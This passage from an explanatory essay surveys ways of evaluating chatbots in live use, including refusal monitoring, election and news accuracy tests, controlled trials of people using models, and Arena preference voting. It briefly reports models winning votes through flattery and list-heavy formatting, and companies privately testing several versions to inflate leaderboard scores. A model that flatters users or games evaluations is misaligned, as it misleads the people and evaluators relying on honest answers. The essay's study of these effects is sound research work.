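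OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT itself through an API, so Dai and colleagues approximate it by counting a page as refused if either the filter flags it or the GPT model declines. This is closer to the product than testing the model alone, but it leaves out memory and the instructions OpenAI adds in the app.

In September 2025, average refusal rates ran from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic about Israel's global image jumped from 20% to 60%, during heavy news coverage of Gaza. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's rate on abortion jumped from 0% to 20%, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill against abortion medication. OpenAI had not announced a change in either case.

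The abortion rise came from only two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the Israel rise probably came from about four, since the researchers initially collected ten pages for each topic. AI Watchman asks for each page only once per round, so some changes may be due to chance. When GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose about a week later, Dai and colleagues reran some of the prompts 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", a control page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular rounds.

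The reruns show that GPT-4.1 really was refusing these pages in September, but nobody ran the prompts 100 times in August, so we can't tell how often it would have refused them then. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase, which seems reasonable given the earlier rounds. They say they can only speculate about the reason.

The timing is weak evidence of a political cause. AI Watchman follows 52 categories on several systems, so a few of its results will change sharply in most months, usually around the same time as some news about the topic. GPT-5 didn't become stricter about Israel when GPT-4.1 did. OpenAI may have been trying out a policy on one model, as Dai and colleagues suggest, or the change may have been a side effect of an unrelated update. Evidence from inside the company, such as a dated record of changes, would be much more informative than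 another round of prompts.

Changes in the measurement can also look like changes in the model. GPT-5 phrases its refusals differently from GPT-4.1, so the researchers had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases to detect them. If a company rewrote its model's standard refusal, the measured refusal rate could fall to zero even though the model still refused. From 15 August 2025, the researchers also retried some prompts with shorter text, because GPT-4.1 often gave length as its reason for refusing. Rounds before that date are therefore not fully comparable with later ones, although the two changes described above both came after it.

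It is also unclear how much the refusals would affect users. People seldom ask a chatbot to repeat a Wikipedia article word for word, and a model that refuses may still answer questions about the subject. GPT-5 often offered a summary instead. The repetition task makes results easy to compare over time, but it only roughly measures access to information.

### The case for continuous monitoring

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, one of AI Watchman's developers, and Alex Engler, a former US government adviser on technology, make a broader case for this kind of work. They argue that language models are dynamic because answers vary by chance and companies change the models and system prompts, sometimes without announcing it. They call the outputs ephemeral because most become inaccessible to the public, so researchers can't find out what a chatbot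 would have told voters last month. They also describe models as embedded in larger products, where even the hardware can affect the answers, and personalised to their users.

The argument from ephemerality seems the strongest of the four. Although a researcher can repeat a badly designed test next year, nobody can go back and ask questions that no one asked before an election. This argument and the fact that models change make a good case for asking questions regularly and keeping the answers.

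Sending more stateless queries won't reveal the effect of an app's filters or a user's memory. AI Watchman measures change over time but not personalisation, and the survey by Wang and colleagues covers personalised accounts only once. A panel of volunteers could cover both by pasting the same prompts into their accounts every month, though keeping them may be difficult, since the survey lost half its participants in a single session.

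Cost is another obstacle. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly for a year would cost about $11,180 to $14,300 in API fees. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times for a reliable result, which would raise the cost to between about $168,000 and $358,000. Even with 20 repeats, the standard error for a page that a model refuses half the time is 11 percentage points. The results would therefore still be more reliable for groups of pages than for single pages.

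Fortune's *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* describes a larger project that put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily in the run-up to the 2024 US presidential election.

### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Election questions suit fixed testing because most have a correct answer that officials publish, and a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots on voters' questions. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

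In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Performance depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

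Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website, as McQue reports. The objection is reasonable, because a model without web search has to answer from its training data and is likely to give old deadlines. But if the website's answers were about as bad, the missing safeguards don't explain many of the mistakes.

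The strength of the reply depends on how many questions the testers repeated on the website. Suppose they asked 50 questions through the developer interface and a different 50 on the website, and Claude's true error rates were 33% and 20%. The difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors, so the two sets of results could easily look comparable. It would be more convincing to ask the same questions both ways on the same day and publish the answers side by side. If the error rates still differed, the website's rate would matter to voters, and the developer interface's rate would matter to companies that build services on Claude.

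In January 2024, about 50 experts rated five models' answers to questions about elections. The test's organisers said in the Las Vegas Sun that the experts had rated half of the answers as inaccurate. The organisers had used developer interfaces, and acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

The 13.9% is an average over the chatbots' answers. The share of voters who were misinformed could be quite different, because some of these products have far more users than others and a voter who asks about a deadline may go on to check it. The test also doesn't show whether people with different stored histories would get different answers. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that an MIT team is studying that question, but its members say it is too early for firm conclusions.

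Results also depend on what counts as a good answer. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions and found that they directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time. An answer can give the right date and still fail that test. It also helps to know how people would have done without the chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used search engines as a comparison. The chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time, which may not be poor compared with search results.

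### News questions in 14 languages

Most of these tests are in English and come from a single organisation. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a much wider one. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They shared a set of news questions and a scoring guide, and their journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

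The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. According to the press release, which Library Learning Space reprinted, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three must have had significant problems in about 35% of theirs on average.

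The shared questions and scoring guide help distinguish local faults from general ones. If only the Czech answers had been poor, the likely cause would have been the assistants' Czech or their access to Czech news. But problems turned up everywhere, and EBU (2025) concluded that they were not tied to any language, market or assistant. That conclusion holds for assistants only in the sense that all four had problems, since Gemini's rate was more than double the others'.

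The 45% figure combines faults that matter to different people. A broadcaster has good reason to care whether an assistant credits the right outlet, but a reader who wants to know who won an election may care only whether the answer is correct. The 20% of answers with major accuracy problems is the more relevant figure for that reader. The graders also worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU uses the results to argue for stricter rules on AI companies. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but it would be useful for outsiders to regrade a sample without knowing which assistant wrote each answer.

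All the study's questions concerned news, so its results don't show that 45% of all ChatGPT answers have a significant problem. Only 10% of respondents in a 2026 Reuters Institute survey used chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). People who do ask chatbots about the news may also choose easier or harder questions than journalists would.

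This was the second round of the research. In the first, published by the BBC in February 2025, 19% of answers that drew on BBC content introduced factual errors, according to Metaxa and Engler. The BBC's results improved somewhat between the two rounds. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, by which time the companies had replaced many of the models behind the assistants. The EBU has said it wants to continue the research on a rolling basis. Repeating some questions word for word, as anchor questions, would help show whether the assistants had improved or the new questions were easier. That will be harder for news than for most subjects, because the correct answer to a question such as who leads a country can change between rounds.

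## Controlled experiments with people using a model

In most of the tests so far, the testers wrote every word the model received. In live use, a person has a problem, decides what to tell the model, reads the answer and then acts. In a controlled experiment, researchers give many people the same problem, let them ask a model about it in their own words, and score their conclusions.

When people are randomly assigned to work with or without a chatbot, the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Comparing people who already use chatbots with people who don't would not be very informative, because the groups may also differ in age, education and the problems they have. Assigning the problems at random too prevents anyone from choosing easier ones for the chatbot.

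The researchers can then give the model the same problems directly. Random assignment doesn't cover this comparison because one side has no people, but the problems and scoring stay the same. The main difference is whether a person or a test script gives the model the problem.

A controlled experiment can measure two differences, both of which can be large at once: how much better people do with the model than without it (the benefit), and how much worse people using the model do than the model alone (the shortfall).

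### A medical trial with 1,298 people

Bean and colleagues ran their trial between August and October 2024 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The three doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

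The participants were adults in the UK, recruited through Prolific. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering), or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the models received the full text of the scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which had no chatbot, did better at naming conditions, at 47%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* The groups showed no statistically significant difference in choosing the right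 action. Overall, people chose it in 43% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% attracted most of the attention, but the choice of action matters more to someone with a brain haemorrhage. The shortfall in choosing the right action is much smaller, because the models weren't very good at it even on their own. Llama 3 alone chose correctly 48.8% of the time, so people who followed its advice perfectly would still have been wrong in about half the cases.

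### Where the right answer got lost

In the transcripts, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, or about 69% on average. This was about 26 points lower than when they were given the full scenario. The rate was at least another 34 points lower in the participants' final answers.

The first loss came largely from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that the participant's first message left out something important in 16. Seven of those 16 participants added details later. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't mention the location, severity or frequency of the pain, and the model suggested indigestion, according to a New York Times report that The Star reprinted as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

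The second loss arose because participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate the shortfall in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. A model that replied to the scenario with five possibilities would therefore have had a considerable advantage over a participant who wrote down one. This can't explain the difference from the control group, unless people in that group also wrote longer lists.

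GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two participants who had the headache scenario. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to an emergency room. It told the other to rest in a dark room. Bean told the press that "very small words make very big differences", but "suddenly" is an important word to a doctor. Lumley (*Medical chatbots*, 2026) points out that sudden onset and a stiff neck are both signs of something very serious. GPT-4o was right to react to the extra detail. Its mistake was to reassure the participant who hadn't mentioned this without asking how the headache had started.

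Lumley, a biostatistician, also rejects the complaint that it is unfair to blame a chatbot for what it wasn't told, since doctors, lawyers and plumbers all have to learn what to ask people who don't know which facts matter. This seems right to me as a standard for a product, but it doesn't settle how to describe the model.

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that the comparison with the models alone was "somewhat misleading", because people with expertise had probably written those queries. Doctors had drafted the scenarios given to the models, so the 94.9% measures performance when a model is given an orderly and complete account. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a similar criticism of medical benchmarks, which start after someone has turned a vague worry into a usable description. Schmid's objection doesn't apply to the comparison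 with the control group, whose members read the same scenarios.

### Whether cheaper tests predicted the failures

Bean and colleagues then checked whether benchmark scores would have predicted the participants' poor results. They took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and compared each model's score with its users' results in each scenario. The models' exam scores were higher than the users' results in 26 of 30 comparisons for choosing an action and in all 30 for identifying conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the participants using it had a success rate below 20%.

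The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the participants' results, but this is weaker evidence because only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and only ten concerned brain haemorrhage. If a model gets 80% of such questions right, its score on six of them has a standard error of about 16 points, so only a strong correlation would be detectable.

Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real participants would do. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the real participants. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. The regression slopes between simulated and real scores were 0.20 to 0.33 for actions and −0.17 to −0.01 for conditions, where a slope of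 1 would mean the scores rose together point for point.

### MMLU questions turned into conversations

Medical scenarios and exam questions are different tasks, so some of the mismatch with MedQA may come from the questions rather than the people. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) avoided this problem by collecting answers to the same 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from models alone, people alone and people using a model. The full dataset has about 144,000 answers and 7,336 conversations.

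The main study had 650 participants from Prolific. Each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to try each of the nine questions alone before they could use the chatbot. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last column covers the participants who went straight to the chatbot.

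| Model | Subject | Model alone | Person alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Elementary maths | 99 | 78 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | High-school maths | 85 | 41 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | College maths | 73 | 28 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | Physics | 97 | 55 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | Moral scenarios | 72 | 73 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Elementary maths | 88 | 81 | 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | High-school maths | 64 | 45 | 62 |
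| Llama-3.1-8b | College maths | 41 | 40 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Physics | 62 | 46 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Moral scenarios | 49 | 79 | 72 |

Unlike the medical trial, ChatBench shows a clear benefit from using a model in most subjects. People with GPT-4o got 70% of the high-school maths questions right, compared with 41% for people alone, but they fell 15 points short of GPT-4o on its own. With Llama, the shortfall mostly disappeared, and on moral scenarios people did far better than the model they were using.

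Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by about 25 points. The lead shrank to 9 points when people used the chatbot from the start, and to 5 when they tried the question themselves first. A company choosing between a large model and a cheap one might decide differently based on the two smaller leads.

The model-alone scores depend on how the evaluator runs the benchmark. Chang and colleagues let the models answer freely and then extracted the choice. Many leaderboards instead make the model reply with a single letter, which leaves it no room to work through a problem. In that format, GPT-4o scored only about 50% on high-school maths, which understated what people could achieve with it. Across all subjects and both models, the single-letter scores differed from the scores of people using a model by 21 points on average, while the free-text scores differed by 10. The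 answer format therefore accounted for about half of the apparent gap between benchmark and use.

Only 34% of the conversations matched the benchmark's assumption that the person restates the question almost exactly, the model answers it and the person submits that answer. Chang and colleagues also looked at over 300 conversations in which people got a question wrong even though GPT-4o alone had answered it correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a related question instead or left out a number.

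In the medical trial, by contrast, at least half of the failures came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. This may be because a maths chatbot usually gives one answer, which the person can match to one of four options, whereas a medical chatbot may give several possibilities and leave the person to choose.

Participants in ChatBench couldn't copy and paste the question. This restriction is sensible because the researchers wanted to imitate someone with a question in their head. A student with a worksheet would probably paste or photograph the question, so the model-alone score may be a better guide for that student.

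ChatBench also suggests that training can make simulated users more like real ones. After Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on part of their data, the correlation between its accuracy and real people's accuracy on new questions rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. Before training, the simulated user made too few of the mistakes people make, as the simulated patients did.

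### Coding benchmarks and programmers' speed

An earlier experiment, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models with better benchmark scores make people more productive. It gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI help, while others had a model that either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The models couldn't see the task descriptions, so the programmers had to explain what they wanted.

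People working without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. GPT-3.5 reduced this by 78 seconds and the larger of two CodeLlama models by 64, while the smaller CodeLlama model added 10 seconds. Only the GPT-3.5 time difference was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. Still, the three models rank in the same order by time saved as they do on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark.

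Users' gains in speed weren't proportional to the models' gains in benchmark score. In the chat version, the larger CodeLlama scored 19% higher than the smaller one on HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but its users were only 8.3% faster (−11.2% to 24.6%). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop translating into practical usefulness after a certain point. That may be true, but with 25 to 35 people per group, the intervals are too wide to establish it. GPT-4o's users were also no faster than GPT-3.5's, though the researchers added the GPT-4o group later, without random assignment.

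Programmers' preferences didn't reliably show which model saved them time. They accepted 5% of the larger CodeLlama's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's, even though the larger one saved time and the smaller one didn't. The difference in acceptance could be due to chance, but they also rated the larger model as less helpful. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow.

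### Assigned problems and paid participants

All three experiments gave people problems that weren't their own. Someone who reads that they have a stiff neck may report it more readily than someone who has one and thinks they slept badly. But a real patient can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse after meals. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate how well people use a model for their own problems. Ethan Goh of Stanford University raised the same concern about the medical trial in the New York Times report.

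Pay is another difference. Participants in the medical trial received £2.25, and nobody's health depended on the result. ChatBench paid $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. In a pilot, adding the ten cents raised accuracy by only about three points. This suggests that small bonuses don't matter much, but it gives little evidence about how carefully people read when they are frightened.

The small number of problems also limits the medical trial. With 600 responses per group, its averages for the ten scenarios are fairly precise, but ten scenarios can't represent everything people ask chatbots about their health. Another limitation is that participants used the models through a research page, without the memory or other features of a commercial product.

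### Experiments with newer models

The models in these experiments are now old. OpenAI told The New York Times that it had retired the model used in the medical trial and that current ChatGPT models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with current models, so it isn't known whether the gap has narrowed for medical advice.

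*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that follow-up questions help. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their symptoms to one of five versions of a Google health agent, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. A list counted as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis the user had received from a clinician, and the accuracy of these four versions was 27.57% higher on average. Users may also welcome such questions. Sayres and colleagues (2025) found that people with health questions valued being asked for details, even when it delayed the answer by several turns.

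SymptomAI solves the problem of assigned scenarios but has other limitations. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, so the researchers had nothing to check the other conversations against. There was no group without AI, so the results can't show a benefit over a search engine. Breda and colleagues also scored the agent's list, not what the user concluded from it. They attribute the poor results in the medical trial largely to incomplete information from users, but more than half of the loss in that trial occurred after the model had named a relevant condition. An agent that asks better questions may fix the loss caused by incomplete information without reducing the loss that occurs later.

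In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions, some with the internet only and some with models from 2025 such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Those with models were about four times as accurate, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. This suggests that this shortfall has persisted beyond at least one generation of models. The sample is small, and some participants had experience of testing language models, so members of the public might benefit less from the models.

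Training in the subject probably helps people use a model well. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which findings to mention and can tell a plausible suggestion from a poor one, both of which participants in the Oxford trial struggled to do.

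A repeat of that trial would now need a different control group, because people who use "whatever they would normally use at home" may well use ChatGPT or read the AI summary at the top of their search results. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to avoid such summaries, and in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week laboratory trial, firewalls blocked every known AI tool. Blocking AI lets researchers measure what a model adds to the older internet. A health service deciding whether to recommend a new product would probably learn more from a control group left free to choose, because that comparison shows whether the product improves on what people already do.

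## Users' votes between two anonymous answers

On a preference platform, people bring their own prompts, whereas participants in the controlled experiments worked on problems that researchers had chosen. Nobody has to write an answer key because users only pick the better of two answers. The best-known platform, Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors read answers from two unnamed models, send as many further messages as they like, and then vote for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply one grading guide.

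### From votes to ratings

A simple win rate would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by giving each model a rating $R$ and assuming that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two ratings. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the formula is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose A is rated 1,450 and B is rated 1,400. The exponent is −50/400, or −0.125, and $10^{-0.125}$ is about 0.75, so A should win 1/1.75, or about 57%, of the votes that pick a winner. A 100-point lead corresponds to 64% and a 400-point lead to 91%. The platform's software looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding 200 points to every rating would not change the predictions.

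A single score per model is a considerable simplification, because one model's lead over another can vary widely by topic. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of nearly 600 points and about 20 points. A model's lead on the leaderboard therefore depends heavily on what visitors ask about.

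The ratings also don't measure whether either answer was good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examined 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. In the 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024. The same voters became harsher over time, so newcomers can't explain the whole rise. Harder prompts might explain some of it, since the study controlled for difficulty labels but had no access to the prompts themselves.

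### Who votes, and on what

Arena's votes are not a random sample of live use, even though real people write the prompts. Visitors choose to take part, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who want to try the latest models. Someone who wants help with a landlord dispute would more likely use the chatbot they already have. Some prompts are plainly tests. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a filter that thins out the most repeated prompts removes around 10% of votes, and another removes the nearly 4% of votes in which visitors tried to make a model reveal its identity.

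Most visitors vote soon after reading the first answers, and conversations in the early data averaged 1.3 turns. A visitor who asks for code can vote without running it, so the vote doesn't show whether the task succeeded. People who rate answers to their own real tasks are better placed to judge that.

Chiang and colleagues checked some of the votes by giving the same pairs of answers, with the models' names hidden, to graduate students, who spent three to five minutes fact-checking each pair. The students agreed with the visitors 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b in 81% of the comparisons, while the two students preferred it in 89% and 87%. The visitors got the order right but understated GPT-4-Turbo's lead, which the researchers attributed mainly to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors. Such errors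 could change the order of two models that are closer in quality.

### Length and formatting

Voters can see at a glance that an answer is long and neatly laid out, but finding a false claim takes work. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *From Lists to Emojis* warns that models can climb preference leaderboards by exploiting a taste for lists, links, bold text and emojis.

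Arena corrects for style by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula that account for differences in length and formatting between the two answers. The fitted ratings then estimate how people would vote if both answers had the same style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when the platform's researchers first did this. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

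Correcting votes for style can remove real differences in quality. An answer may be longer because it covers a side effect that the other left out, and the formula can't fully separate that from padding. Arena concedes a similar problem with tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better. In August 2025 the platform stopped correcting its web-search leaderboard by default, because style affected those votes differently from votes on other tasks.

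### The Leaderboard Illusion dispute

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) raised a more serious challenge. The team was led from Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. They combined data on two million votes and 243 models, and objected mainly to private testing, which let a company enter several unnamed versions of a forthcoming model, see their scores and publish only the best. They counted 27 such versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release.

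Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions of a model are identical, because each score includes some random error. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. It will then appear to be able to win 53% of votes against an equally good model.

The two sides disagree about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures from their simulation, a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions and a gain of about 100 points from 10. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Arena's estimate is more believable for versions of equal quality.

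Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a company can exploit this noise by entering twice and keeping the better score.

New votes won't remove the advantage if one version really is better at winning votes. Arena sees it as a benefit that testing helps companies find their best model. But the version that wins the most votes may not be the one the company releases. Meta's Llama 4 entry, for example, was a version customised for human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that it would add the publicly released version and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

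The dispute about data is partly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the platform, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models' true share was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues separately list 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, and the two shares add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

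Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of the data to test whether it helps. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that developers can train for this style of prompt, and the same training brought limited benefits on other tasks. Arena is right that the experiment doesn't show a gain in human votes, because ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to a fixed set of 500 prompts.

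### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three per company. Arena has done neither, and its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several versions and receive the results privately. But since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release, which should correct most of the inflation from luck. It now also keeps a public list of retired models and requires any company that launches a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the same one.

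Some of the votes now come from more ordinary use. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it started counting those votes. The prompts in these chats are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena now corrects for two new biases that came with the change: voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival platform that also collects votes during ongoing chats and corrects for loading time as well as style.

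### Voters recruited to match the population

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, addressed self-selection by recruiting voters. Their project, HUMAINE, which belongs to the survey company Prolific, paid 23,404 people in the UK and the US to compare 28 models. The participants came from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and had to send at least three messages, each of which went to both models being compared. The researchers then weighted the results to match census data.

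Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Voters' preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Some of these shifts may reflect only small differences in preference, because many models in the middle of the table have nearly equal scores.

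Participants' comparisons ended in a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Most everyday conversations probably give a model little opportunity to do anything unsafe, so votes are a weak way to compare models on safety.

By June 2026 the project covered 51 models. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that longer answers did not win more often, but flattery helped slightly. When the same two models were compared, an answer one standard deviation more flattering than usual relative to its rival had 1.12 times the odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 53%. Reasoning models scored high for helpfulness and completeness but ranked in the bottom half for preference. A language model scored the answers for flattery and quality, so these results also depend on the accuracy of its scores.

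Census weighting makes the voters resemble the adult population, but daily chatbot users may differ from that population. Participants were also paid to have a conversation, and may have picked topics they would not otherwise have discussed with a chatbot.

### Whether benchmark scores predict votes

Votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers would like to predict them from benchmarks. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared scores on 160 benchmarks with the preferences of 2,104 paid annotators. For more than 13,000 single prompts and longer dialogues, at least three annotators compared each Llama 2 conversation with one from GPT-3.5. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the annotators' preferences. Ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to elicit dishonest or harmful answers tended to fall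 as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for open-ended questions and for language help, such as making a sentence friendlier, were largely unrelated to benchmark scores.

These correlations come from only four models, all from the Llama 2 family and differing mainly in size. Larger models tend to do better on most things, so almost any two measures of quality would rise together. With four data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's ratings from the other three with some success, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. The study provides little evidence on whether benchmarks could rank models of similar size from different companies.

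Automated tests designed to imitate human preferences do better across a wider range of models. AlpacaEval, which has a language model choose between answers, used to favour long ones. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) found that correcting for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% for ArenaHard. Such figures are high partly because strong and weak models are easy to tell apart, and they can hide disagreements about which of the top five is best. The correlations also may not hold once developers train for the test.

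Individual votes are much harder to predict than rankings. Prolific used the content of each conversation to predict which answer a person would pick, and was right about 66% of the time. Using a language model that read both answers raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. The remaining errors could come from real preferences that the methods missed or from people's inconsistency. Showing the same people the same comparisons twice would help distinguish the two, but Prolific hasn't yet done this.

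### Vibe-testing and personal rankings

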